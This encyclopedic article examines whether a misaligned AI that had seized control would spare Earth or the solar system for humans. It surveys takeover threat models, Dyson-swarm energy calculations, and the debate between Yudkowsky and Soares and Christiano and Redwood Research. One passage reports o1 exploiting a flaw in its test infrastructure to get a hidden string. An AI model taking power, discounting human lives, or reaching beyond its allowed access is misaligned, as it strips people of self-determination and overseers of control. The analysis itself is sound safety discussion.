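# Earth or the solar system as a reserve for humanity under a misaligned AI

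## What a reserve for humanity would be

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a reserve for humanity is a place that an AI leaves fit for human life after taking power against human wishes and starting to use everything else for its own ends. The place could be all or part of Earth, several sealed habitats, or the entire solar system. Researchers disagree about whether any of this would happen. Some expect an AI with no interest in humans to use up Earth along with the other planets. Others think the AI would give up so little by sparing Earth that even a faint interest in humans would lead it to do so. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so the evidence consists of arguments about what such an AI would want and physical calculations of what its industry would do to a planet.

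The subject is speculative, but some of the people who work on it think it could be settled soon. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes more of the lecture. Christiano put the chance of a takeover in those three years at roughly even if AI development continued as fast as possible. He said a takeover would more or less end human self-determination even if people lived through it. He also thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or shortly afterwards "if we were unable to maintain a habitable environment". These are one researcher's judgements. The question of a reserve begins with his remark about a habitable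 environment.

### Takeover and what follows it

A misaligned AI is one whose aims differ from what its makers and users intended. The difference may be slight, but the cases that matter here are more severe. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, concerns AIs that end up "egregiously going against the intentions of their developer" and that no other group of humans controls.

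Takeover means that misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over what happens to civilization. In Toronto, Christiano described systems that would control Earth as humans do today. Anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Redwood Research does not count it as a takeover if AIs acquire this power by paying or trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. Under that definition, a society that gradually sold its industry to machines and received what they had promised would not have been taken over, even if its members ended up living somewhere much like a reserve.

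A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of one within a year if developers do not slow down. A takeover might not require a superintelligence, but planet-scale engineering very probably would. Most writing about reserves assumes that a superintelligence exists by the time construction starts.

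Industrial expansion here means the rapid growth of factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves. Redwood Research regards it as the probable cause of human extinction under an AI that has all the power and no reason to keep people alive. People would die as a byproduct, because they and their planet were in the way. Industry might boil the oceans, use up the living world for energy and materials, or take the planet apart. Redwood Research also considers an AI that kills people to win or hold power, and one that actively wants them dead. A reserve that took few of the AI's resources would address only the industrial danger.

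The largest project usually in view is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors around the Sun that together catch much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson published the idea in 1960 as something for astronomers to look for around other stars, reasoning that a species whose energy supply kept growing could come to surround its star. In reply to letters about the paper he explained that he had not meant a solid shell, which would be "mechanically impossible", but a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Wright (2020), in a review of the literature, works through the reasons. One is that a star exerts no net gravitational force on a perfect shell around it, whether or not the star sits at the centre. Nothing would hold the shell in place, and without constant correction a small disturbance would let it drift into the star. Separate collectors orbit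 as planets do and avoid the problem. (Many authors, Wright among them, write "Dyson sphere" for the swarm too.)

A swarm of collectors around the Sun could block Earth's sunlight. It would also need material, and Dyson later argued that a builder could in principle dismantle planets to get enough. The energy the swarm used would end up as waste heat, which it would have to radiate away, mostly as infrared, the invisible light that warm objects give off. Dyson proposed to find swarms by that glow. Infrared heats a planet but cannot drive photosynthesis in plants, so if Earth received the swarm's waste heat instead of sunlight, it would be warm but crops would not grow.

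### The basic quantities

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of it, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. This fraction is the area of a disc with Earth's radius (about 6,400 kilometres) divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit (about 150 million kilometres). Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, so the sunlight reaching Earth is more than 8,000 times human energy use, and the Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times human energy use.

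Earth therefore receives a minute share of the Sun's light, and most arguments for a reserve start from that fact. Exponential growth complicates those arguments. Suppose an industry on Earth starts at the level of present human energy use and keeps doubling. It would use as much power as all the sunlight Earth intercepts after 13 doublings, and as much as the Sun's entire output after 44. If each doubling took a year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the industry would reach the second point 31 years after the first. An AI that expanded on the ground would thus upset Earth's energy balance, in which a planet at steady temperature radiates as much power as it absorbs or produces, while almost all of the Sun's light was still unused. The abundance of energy in space protects Earth only if the AI moves its growth there early.

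### Four kinds of reserve

The most familiar kind of reserve is the whole Earth with its biosphere. Oceans, air, forests and farms keep functioning, and people live more or less where they live now. The AI has to keep heavy industry off the planet or limit it to what the climate can tolerate, and leave Earth its sunlight or supply a good substitute.

A reserve could also cover part of Earth, such as a continent or a group of islands, with the AI's industry on the rest. The atmosphere and oceans carry heat and pollution across any border, so the reserve would stay livable only if the AI limited how much of both its industry produced.

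Closed habitats require much less of the AI. People would live in sealed structures with their own air, water and food while the planet outside became unfit for life. Redwood Research raises this possibility, warning that an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, and keep people in a shelter. The energy needed is small compared with the figures above. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 8 × 10^11 watts, a twenty-fifth of what humanity now uses, though growing their food under lamps would take far more.

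At the other extreme, the AI might leave humans the solar system and keep the other stars for itself. Humans would then have about two billion times as much sunlight as if they were left only Earth. The solar system is still a tiny part of the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a civilization starting now could get to before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. But an AI that takes power on Earth has only the solar system's matter and energy to build its first starships. It would have to build modestly here and grow elsewhere, or use the solar system heavily for a time and then give back whatever was left.

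An AI could keep people in existence with even fewer resources by scanning their brains and running them as software. In its essay, Redwood Research ranks preserving Earth as taking the most resources, followed by keeping human bodies alive and then keeping uploads. Uploading is not a reserve in the sense used here, because it leaves no place for living bodies, and Redwood Research counts it as death for anyone who would object to it on reflection. The ranking still matters because an argument that an AI would keep some humans alive shows only that it would maintain closed habitats or uploads. A further argument is needed to show that it would preserve a living Earth.

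### From Moravec to "space is big"

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) imagined a version of the idea in which nobody seizes power. By the middle of the twenty-first century, fully automated companies would do nearly all productive work. Humans would keep the vote, tax the companies and live on the proceeds. The machines would obey because their makers had built corporate law into their characters. High taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth, along with cheap energy and open room elsewhere, would push heavy research out to the asteroids. The Moon might be off limits, especially to enterprises that would change how it looks. People could enhance themselves beyond fixed bounds if they gave up their legal standing as humans, including the right to live on Earth. Superintelligence, "too dangerous for Earth", would grow in space, where it would have room for a very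 long time.

Moravec's reserve was the whole Earth, protected by law and backed by "police" clauses that he thought might extend to planetary defence. He also saw how this protection could weaken. Some companies in space would lose their parent firms on Earth, and with them any contact with human voters. In space, he wrote, an entity that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten". The companies would redesign themselves, and the old built-in laws would matter less and less.

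Moravec was blunter in a 1995 *Wired* interview, extracts of which are in Elon University's database of old predictions. He called the orphaned research divisions "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected them to turn all the local material into machines running on all the available solar energy, which is close to a Dyson swarm. In another extract, he predicted that the machines in space would surpass those on Earth and eventually want the planet as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He did not seem troubled. He thought the end would be swift and painless, and that the machines would remember humans as their ancestors.

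Hans Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) only partly matches the picture sometimes credited to it, of robot industry in space and an Earth kept safe for people. In The Futurist's summary of the book, *Robots* (1999), robot corporations mine asteroids and set up factories in space, and humans may sink to the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets. But Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, promised only that "tame" superintelligences could be induced to protect and support humans "for a while", and wrote that the future belonged to the "wild" ones. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, a review for mathematicians, took the book to mean that robots would inherit Earth, the Sun, the Moon and the stars. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a post to an internet mailing list, had already described Moravec's scenario as "temporary stability". The same post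 contrasts Moravec with another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis, who expected immediate war, in which the builders of superintelligent machines would flee to space and their opponents would follow to destroy them.

In the 2020s a simpler argument became common, particularly among the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. They said that space is so vast that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth and would leave it alone. Moravec's scheme had the same vast spaces, but it also had voters, taxes and machines built to obey the law, and he still did not expect it to last. The newer argument relies on the size of space alone. That size means an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to give up even that little. The serious positions differ over where such a reason might come from.

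### Three views and what divides them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that an indifferent AI, one that gives no weight to what happens to humans, would take Earth too, because it has a use for the planet's matter and sunlight but no reason to keep the people. Christiano and Redwood Research think that weak concern, a very small weight on existing people's survival or wishes, would probably be enough to save many of them, because the AI would give up so little by sparing them. Another view is that the AI might keep humans alive because aliens it later meets could reward it for doing so, or as part of acausal trade, in which agents that never meet cooperate by each acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

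These positions overlap. Redwood Research agrees that everyone would die if AIs held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive. The dispute is largely about how likely a misaligned AI is to be wholly indifferent to humans, given that its makers trained it on human writing and human approval. An AI with weak concern for humans might also fail to act on it. People and organizations are bad at carrying out minor wishes unrelated to their main business, even when doing so would take little effort, and an AI might be too. Competition with rival AIs might also leave it unable to attend to anything else.

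Other disagreements are about physics and how much an AI would lose by sparing Earth. We can calculate how much industry Earth can carry before it overheats, and whether a planet inside a Dyson swarm can keep its sunlight and temperature. The AI's loss depends partly on those answers and partly on delay, since an AI that holds back for Earth's sake starts its wider expansion later. How much the delay matters to the AI depends on its discount rate, the rate at which it values results less the later they come. A patient AI would hardly notice a lost month, but a very impatient one could value that month more than all human lives combined.

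## The view that an indifferent AI would take Earth too

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to warn about superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. Both expect a misaligned superintelligence to use up Earth along with everything else in reach. They claim this would happen if the AI were indifferent to people, and they predict that an AI built with anything like today's methods would not care about people in any way that did them good. Most objections to their conclusion are to the prediction. The conditional claim is harder to refute, and it is their answer to the argument that space is big enough for an AI to leave Earth alone.

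### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, sets out the conditional claim in replies to an imagined doubter. He begins with Yudkowsky's old line that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". He adds that living things are also fuel, and that an AI that burned the biosphere could think and build faster for a while, launch its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range.

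Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but said he had not checked the figure for years. It is about right for land. Living things hold roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in land plants, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10^22 joules, or some 30 years of present human energy use. But the Sun emits that much energy in about 50 microseconds, so the biosphere is useful as fuel only early on, while most of the AI's industry is still on Earth.

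The doubter then asks why the AI wouldn't leave people alone and mine asteroids instead. Soares replies that the Sun holds a great deal of energy, and that if the AI encloses the Sun or takes it apart, the biosphere will freeze and people will die without being attacked. He also thinks the relevant comparison is between the energy in the biosphere and the energy the AI would spend extracting it. The Sun's greater energy would matter if the AI had to choose between the two, but it can harvest both. An industry that copies itself soon has enough machines to take on any project that yields more than it uses up. At the very start, the AI does have to choose where to put its few machines, but they are all on Earth.

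Soares's other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to contest the first. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch all of them indefinitely while some tried to evade surveillance. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that assigning several superintelligent police to each person would take few resources compared with keeping those people alive. Another reader suggested that the AI need only wreck human technology, since eight billion people without industry could not build a rival, though most of them depend on supply chains and might die anyway. These replies suggest that an AI with some reason to keep people could do so safely. An indifferent AI would have no reason to spend resources on police, and would deal with the threat in whatever way took the least effort.

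In the comments on the post, Christiano objected that even a slight concern for people would outweigh gains this small. Soares answered that he was explaining only why an utterly indifferent AI would kill people, and he accepted that this alone does not show that everyone will die. He also wasn't confident that humanity would get no future at all, and mentioned "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" and an alien zoo as possibilities.

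### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky responded to the "space is big" argument in a 2024 Twitter thread, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He estimates that an AI with a complete Dyson swarm would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, though the gap might have to be larger in practice. The same share of the roughly $170 billion that the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had at the time is $77.18. Arnault's wealth doesn't mean he will send you that money, and Yudkowsky argues that an AI's abundant energy likewise doesn't mean it will leave Earth its sunlight.

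Yudkowsky was making a narrower point than many readers assumed, and was not calling Arnault stingy. Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted one, but his wanting it would explain nearly everything about the purchase, and his $170 billion very little. Even if he spent $77 each on random things, he would run out of money before paying for three billion of them. There are far more things than that to pay for, so any particular one would probably get nothing.

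Let E be the Sun's output, f the fraction that Earth intercepts, and U(E) the value to the AI of what it can do with energy E. If more energy always lets the AI do slightly better, then U(E) is greater than U((1 − f)E), however small f is. The AI will spare Earth's sunlight only if it places a value V on doing so that is greater than U(E) − U((1 − f)E). A large solar system makes that difference small but does not make V positive, so its size does not save Earth if the AI does not care. Anyone who thinks Earth would survive has to argue either that V is above zero, because the AI cares about people or gets something out of them, or that U stops rising once the AI has enough energy.

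Yudkowsky adds that the size of the solar system would hardly matter even if developers knew how to make an AI care. A few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth would power every human body, and a caring AI could spare that much without using any asteroids.

### Trade and the horses

Trade is the obvious selfish reason for an AI to keep people. Yudkowsky compares relying on trade to planning to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. The plan works only if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77 and has no cheaper way to get one.

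People who expect trade to protect humans often cite comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Hours to get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
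| Hours to get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns. The labour that makes one hot dog could make 2.25 buns in Freedonia and only 1.5 in Sylvania, so both countries gain from trading at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog. Suppose they trade at two. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted, and trading saves Freedonia one hour of labour and Sylvania five.

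Yudkowsky accepts all of this, but objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. To extend his example, suppose Freedonia becomes a thousand times as productive at both goods. It still gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, so the same deal is open. The deal still saves Sylvania five hours, but now saves Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. Sylvania's fields, worked with Freedonian methods, might yield a thousand times what the Sylvanians get from them. Freedonia still gains from trade, as Ricardo's principle implies, but it would gain far more by seizing the fields. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European arrival in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on.

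A worker can also lose out without any theft, if the value of the work falls below the cost of keeping the worker alive, as happened to horses when cars arrived. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, an online answer accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the horse population fell by upwards of 80 percent from its peak around 1910. It fell even though horses were still useful for some farm work and for sport. The horses that remained had a use or had owners who were fond of them. Soares had earlier made a similar argument about cows, which he said survive partly because nobody can yet rearrange their matter into something people would rather have.

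The horse analogy is incomplete because people, unlike horses, own the land they live on, and an owner can live on rent even if nobody will pay for her labour. Whether she keeps the land depends on who enforces the titles, not on comparative advantage, and after a takeover the AI enforces them.

The fifth chapter of the book extends the argument to other roles that people might fill. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which mostly agrees with the book, summarizes the chapter as arguing that humans would not be the best workers, trading partners or even pets, because a superintelligence could design something better for each purpose. In this summary, humans would also be a nuisance because they might set off nuclear weapons or build a rival, and because keeping them alive would limit how much the AI could heat Earth while generating energy.

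### Why some AI would want all the sunlight

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the hidden assumption that more energy is always better for the AI, which he acknowledges and defends at length. He and Soares use "want" to describe behavior, without claiming that an AI has feelings. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a critical review of their book, they say a chess program wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

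Yudkowsky's short defence is that developers would reject AIs with modest aims and keep building others. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or some startup would carry on. Similarly, some people stop working after they have earned a million dollars, but others, such as Elon Musk, don't. One AI that wants a lot of resources is therefore enough for Earth to be taken, provided that the modest ones can't or won't restrain it.

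Yudkowsky's longer defence starts with o1, OpenAI's latest model when he wrote. Testers gave it a security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, but a fault in the test setup kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network and found that another fault gave it access to the software that ran the test machines. It tried to repair the program, then launched a fresh copy with a command that printed the string. He attributes this persistence to training, in which OpenAI reinforced chains of reasoning that reached correct answers and so taught the model to notice errors, back up and try another route. He expects companies to strengthen these habits as they train AIs on harder problems, such as curing cancer.

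He also cites Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. He says a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two when it was sure of winning is possible, but no simpler to build. Other games support his argument less. The Go program AlphaGo often gave up points late in games it was certain to win, apparently because its makers had trained it only to win, not to win by a lot. HexHex, a program for the board game Hex, would not take the quickest route to a sure victory. When its developers penalised long routes, the penalty either had no effect or made the program play worse. Training can evidently produce a system that stops seeking further gains once its goal is secure, which means that its U, in the notation above, levels off.

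Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* that an AI with many goals is insatiable if even one of them has no limit. Similarly, a person wants only so much oxygen but might go on improving the world without limit. Even a goal that looks complete can absorb more resources if the AI is never quite certain it has achieved it, or wants to defend the result against aliens who might arrive in millions of years. This is a good answer to the example of AlphaGo, because the rules of Go end the game and leave no doubt about who won, while an AI acting in the physical world has no such rules.

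An AI that disliked effort, rather than having a goal it could satisfy, might still build a successor that wants as much as it can get. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person with a chance to create a tireless servant, which could well be the laziest thing to do. More technically, an agent that accepts any plan above some threshold can accept a plan to build an agent that maximises. This doesn't show that a lazy AI would build one, since many other plans would also pass the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that training would give an AI only a "surface patch" of laziness, which would not last as the AI grew and modified itself, and they doubt that a company would want to sell an AI that was lazy about its users' requests. Some people who are more hopeful about contented AIs accept a limit of this kind. *The case for satiating cheaply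 satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours giving AIs some of the things they want that take few resources to provide, but concedes that this can't keep working as AIs become vastly more powerful than humanity.

An interest in purely digital things would not keep an AI off the planet either, because it would still need matter for computers and some way to cool them. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* that people have no instinctive love of copper, but they dig enormous pits to get metal for the things they do want.

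The most awkward point Yudkowsky and Soares raise for the "space is big" argument is that even an AI content with a few solar systems would begin on Earth. The most straightforward way for it to reach those solar systems, they observe, would be to extract Earth's resources until the planet was uninhabitable. An AI whose U levels off wouldn't need the last of Earth's sunlight, and it could achieve everything it wanted without killing anyone. But if it didn't care about people, it would have no reason to avoid harming them as it expanded, and it might not bother to.

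### Charity, pensions and national parks

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected to Arnault as his example of a billionaire. Arnault gives to charity, about $100 million by one reader's estimate, so someone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another reader pointed out that Arnault could not give $77 to everyone in the world, which would cost over $600 billion, whereas humanity needs the AI to spare only one Earth. The counter-reply was that an AI would have no particular reason to choose humanity as the beneficiary. Arnault gives to causes he favours, and an AI could favour older AI models, other species or something nobody has thought of. One objector answered that humans are not a random charity, because they made AI possible. An indifferent AI would have no reason to act on that, because it would not care where it came from.

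Another reader changed the story so that you founded a company that earned $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it up until it earned $170 billion a year. You now ask him to keep paying you the original $77 so that you don't starve. This is closer to humanity's position, because people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have. The reader thought the real Arnault would agree, and that may be true. But he would do so out of sympathy, a sense of fairness, or a wish to protect his reputation. The first two are forms of caring, and the third requires somebody whose opinion can hurt him. The reader granted that the example might not apply to a superintelligence.

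Another comparison is with national parks. Earth makes up about 0.2 percent of the combined mass of the planets, and humans have set aside a larger share of Earth's land than that. A critic replied that humans protect scraps of low-value land, mostly for their own pleasure and when it doesn't cost too much. Defenders of the comparison answered that some parks lie near large cities or hold valuable timber and ore, and that parks produce little because the law forbids people to exploit them. Neither side allowed for how the value of Earth to an AI would change. At first all of the AI's factories would be on Earth, making it the worst possible place for a park. If life on Earth survived until most of the AI's industry was in space, Earth would be a minor holding and the comparison would fit better.

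Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the example of chimpanzees, and AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) makes the same point with orangutans. Both species are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wishes them harm, because people also want land and wood. Humans did not have to choose between their own territory and the chimpanzees', so they took both. Parks suggest that concern can protect a habitat and the apes suggest that it may not be enough, but in both cases the reserves that exist are there because somebody wanted them.

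Apart from the remark about Arnault's good name, these replies dispute only the assumption of indifference. They suppose the AI has a motive like those that lead people to fund charities or protect forests. Kraus, too, mainly criticizes parts of the book's argument that come before the narrow claim. He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, or what would happen before the first superhuman AI. For example, he doubts their comparison of AI training to natural selection, since evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

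The two authors are also very confident in the prediction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, though they intend the book's title as a warning, like one shouted to a friend about to drink poison, rather than a statement of certainty. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they add that an AI that did want to preserve people would probably want to edit them first. The sunlight argument doesn't provide the evidence about what training does to an AI's motives that such confidence requires.

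### Selfish reasons to spare Earth

A few objections grant that the AI is indifferent but deny that it would take Earth. Guive Assadi makes the most developed one in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He argues that humans should give AIs property rights so that AIs come to rely on the same system of ownership as people. AIs would then have a reason not to kill or rob humans, because doing so would undermine a system that is extremely valuable to them. An AI that saw others take humans' land might also expect its own property to be taken next.

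Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had already argued over a similar idea. A sceptic thought that superintelligences would find a way to agree on a rule that dispossessed only humans, who would consume a good deal and produce nothing. A defender answered that AIs would vary widely in ability, so a rule against unproductive owners would also threaten many AIs. Earth's small value helps the defender. If Earth's sunlight adds less than a billionth to the AIs' income, even a slight risk to the property system they all depend on could outweigh the gain from taking Earth. The size of the solar system does matter, then, once an AI has some selfish reason to hold back. The narrow claim that size alone gives an AI no reason to spare Earth survives, because the reason comes from the property system. But an indifferent AI in such a world might well leave Earth alone.

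Human resistance could have a similar effect. Fighting people would be a mistake for an AI if it used more resources than the AI gained, even if the amount was small. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a superintelligence with advanced enough technology could kill everyone using almost no resources. They also argue that energy gained early is worth more than its share of the total suggests, because it lets the AI launch more probes before distant galaxies pass out of reach.

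Both objections are much weaker after a takeover. By then the AI has overcome or avoided human resistance and has shown that it does not feel bound by human law. Several AIs might still respect one another's property while dividing up what had belonged to people, much as colonial powers took other people's land even while fighting one another. A single AI with no rivals has no need to keep anyone's trust, unless it expects to meet others later.

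## The view that a small amount of concern would be enough

Christiano mainly disputes the prediction that a misaligned AI would be wholly indifferent to people, rather than the claim that a wholly indifferent AI would kill them. He gave his reasons in two long online exchanges with Soares in 2023. He used "kindness" narrowly, to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word implied too much. Christiano thought an AI would probably go to trivial trouble for people and that this would be enough, but he did not predict that it would make sacrifices for them.

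He argues that sparing people would take almost none of the AI's resources, and that humans show far more concern for weak creatures than this would require. He adds that a mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include some concern for people, and that training would not remove such a small amount. Soares replies to each point.

### One part in a trillion

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. If that is right, a preference of about the same size for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them. A trillionth of what the world produces in a year is about $100. He thinks humanity would pay more than that each year for all sorts of odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting famous gods who almost certainly don't exist.

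A reader of Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 essay for Redwood Research gave an example of such an AI. It loses one unit of value for every living human it kills, gains 1,000 units from each star it uses itself, and would gain 10 from each star it gave to humans. Killing eight billion people would therefore lose it as much value as it gains from eight million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system if that were the only way to keep people alive. But it would gain a hundred times more from using a second star itself than from giving it to humans, so it would create a reserve and do nothing more for humanity.

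As the example also shows, the argument works only if the AI cares about something that a small amount of resources can satisfy completely, such as the survival of people who already exist. If its concern were instead for the total amount of human happiness, and it valued a star full of happy people a hundredth as much as a star full of its own projects, it would put every star into its projects and leave nothing for people, even though it cared about them a little.

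Soares grants that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people's preferences in precisely the right way, those people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he argues that an AI could still reject an option that takes almost no resources if it preferred a similar one. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he says that to keep humans alive, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than it would enjoy whatever puppets it could build from their bodies, and the puppets would need no more resources than the humans. Soares counts replacing people with an "optimized" imitation of humanity as killing them.

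Christiano had tried to exclude this case from the start. People like the look of cows, he said, and some improved cow-shaped object might satisfy that liking better, but they also care slightly about whether actual cows get what those cows want. An AI with that attitude to actual people would not accept an imitation as a substitute, and it could use the rest of the universe to build imitations if it wanted some. Soares doubted that even humans would do both, for example by copying an alien civilization so that they could satisfy one copy and improve the other. The two men therefore disagree about what the AI would care about. Concern for particular people would protect them from replacement, but concern for a kind of thing that people happen to resemble probably would not.

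### Humans as the only example

Christiano thinks humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, devote well over a millionth of their resources to protecting what weak creatures want. A millionth of world output is roughly $100 million a year. Conservation alone receives far more, although much of that money is spent for people's own benefit. He understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 percent sure that an AI's kindness would be below one part in a trillion. AIs would then be at least a million times less kind than humans, and he asked why humans would be so unusual.

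One possible answer is that humans are a biased sample, since any species might pick out one of its own quirks and assume it is common. Christiano replied that the complaint would be fair if he had noticed that humans like art and concluded that AIs would too. But any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, will wonder whether the AI will spare it, so humans did not choose the question because of something peculiar to them.

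Soares restated Christiano's argument, as he understood it, in rough numbers. The one intelligent species we have seen developed concern for others, so we might start with about a 50 percent chance that the next kind of mind will too. Arguments about the accidents of human history could reduce that to 10 percent, but hardly to 0.1 percent, especially for a very weak preference. Soares did not adopt these figures, but he said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people and warp them instead of killing them, to odds of at least 1 in 1,000.

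He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could instead set the fish on a path to growing wiser and learning friendship. He expects that people who met a young alien civilization would want to teach it friendship too, rather than grant its wishes or leave it alone. On this account, people have a strong urge to improve whatever they care about. An AI that cared about humans might also want to improve them, and its idea of an improved human might be nothing like ours.

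Christiano thought this misdescribed ordinary people, though perhaps not some utilitarians. He expected most people to try something else if the creatures they were helping hated the help. He imagined a weak alien species arguing about humans before they arrived, and thought that a member who was certain the humans would impose a transformation as bad as murder would be wrong. Soares answered that he was worried about help the recipients might approve of at every step, not help they would hate at the time. They could still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the outset, much as a teenager with a foolish philosophy might commit to it for life if he had the power. Another reader asked why somebody with that worry wouldn't leave the aliens alone.

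That reader has a point about a reserve. Leaving people alone on a living planet would be enough, and it requires much less understanding of human wishes than improving their lives does. The fish in Soares's example are also still alive at the end. Reshaping people would threaten their survival only if it went very far, but it could go that far. Redwood Research counts changing somebody into an extremely different person without informed consent as death, for instance if an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it.

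### Many preferences, many chances

Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be messy. If they come from a great many loosely related parts, only one of those parts has to include some concern for people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI has a million preferences of equal weight, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being a preference for people's survival. The chance that at least one of them is comes to

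1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent.

That one preference would carry a millionth of the total weight, a thousand times what would be needed if sparing people took a billionth of the AI's resources. The result depends heavily on the preferences being independent. If they all come from the same few causes, they will tend to all include concern or all leave it out, so there are effectively only a few chances instead of a million. Christiano made the same qualification.

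Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of this argument in an online answer accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from every concept they encounter, which they suspect is a human habit rooted in peer pressure and tribal life. Even if an AI did acquire a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", as one among millions or billions of preferences, they think the hope that this would be enough is an illusion, because the phrase can mean too many things.

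The AI might grant any wish, within an energy limit, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might separate people so that they can't kill each other, but let most of them ruin their minds with badly chosen wishes. It might build them a small habitable world and satisfy their spite as faithfully as their love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted all animals as people, with nearly equal weight, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Soares had raised the same difficulty with Christiano, asking what an AI that satisfies preferences would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. Soares thinks the AI would have to work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and he doubts that many AIs would care about that in particular.

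Preferences also interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could, and the two authors expect an AI to edit humans in a similar way. They do not think of a partly aligned AI as having all human values at a low weight.

To put the objection into the same arithmetic, suppose only one in a hundred kinds of concern leaves people in a condition they would accept. The 63 percent in the example then falls to about 1 percent. The actual drop depends on which condition is meant. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which kinds of concern would produce a wonderful future. Very few of their examples would, but several leave living people in a habitable place. A small world that indulges everyone's spite, or one that keeps the values of the 2020s forever, is still a reserve, though possibly a terrible one (the researcher Wei Dai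 has worried that some such outcomes would be worse than death). Their list is therefore better evidence that a reserve might be a bad place to live than that there would be no reserve. They say these are examples, not predictions, and that they don't really expect an AI to start down this path at all.

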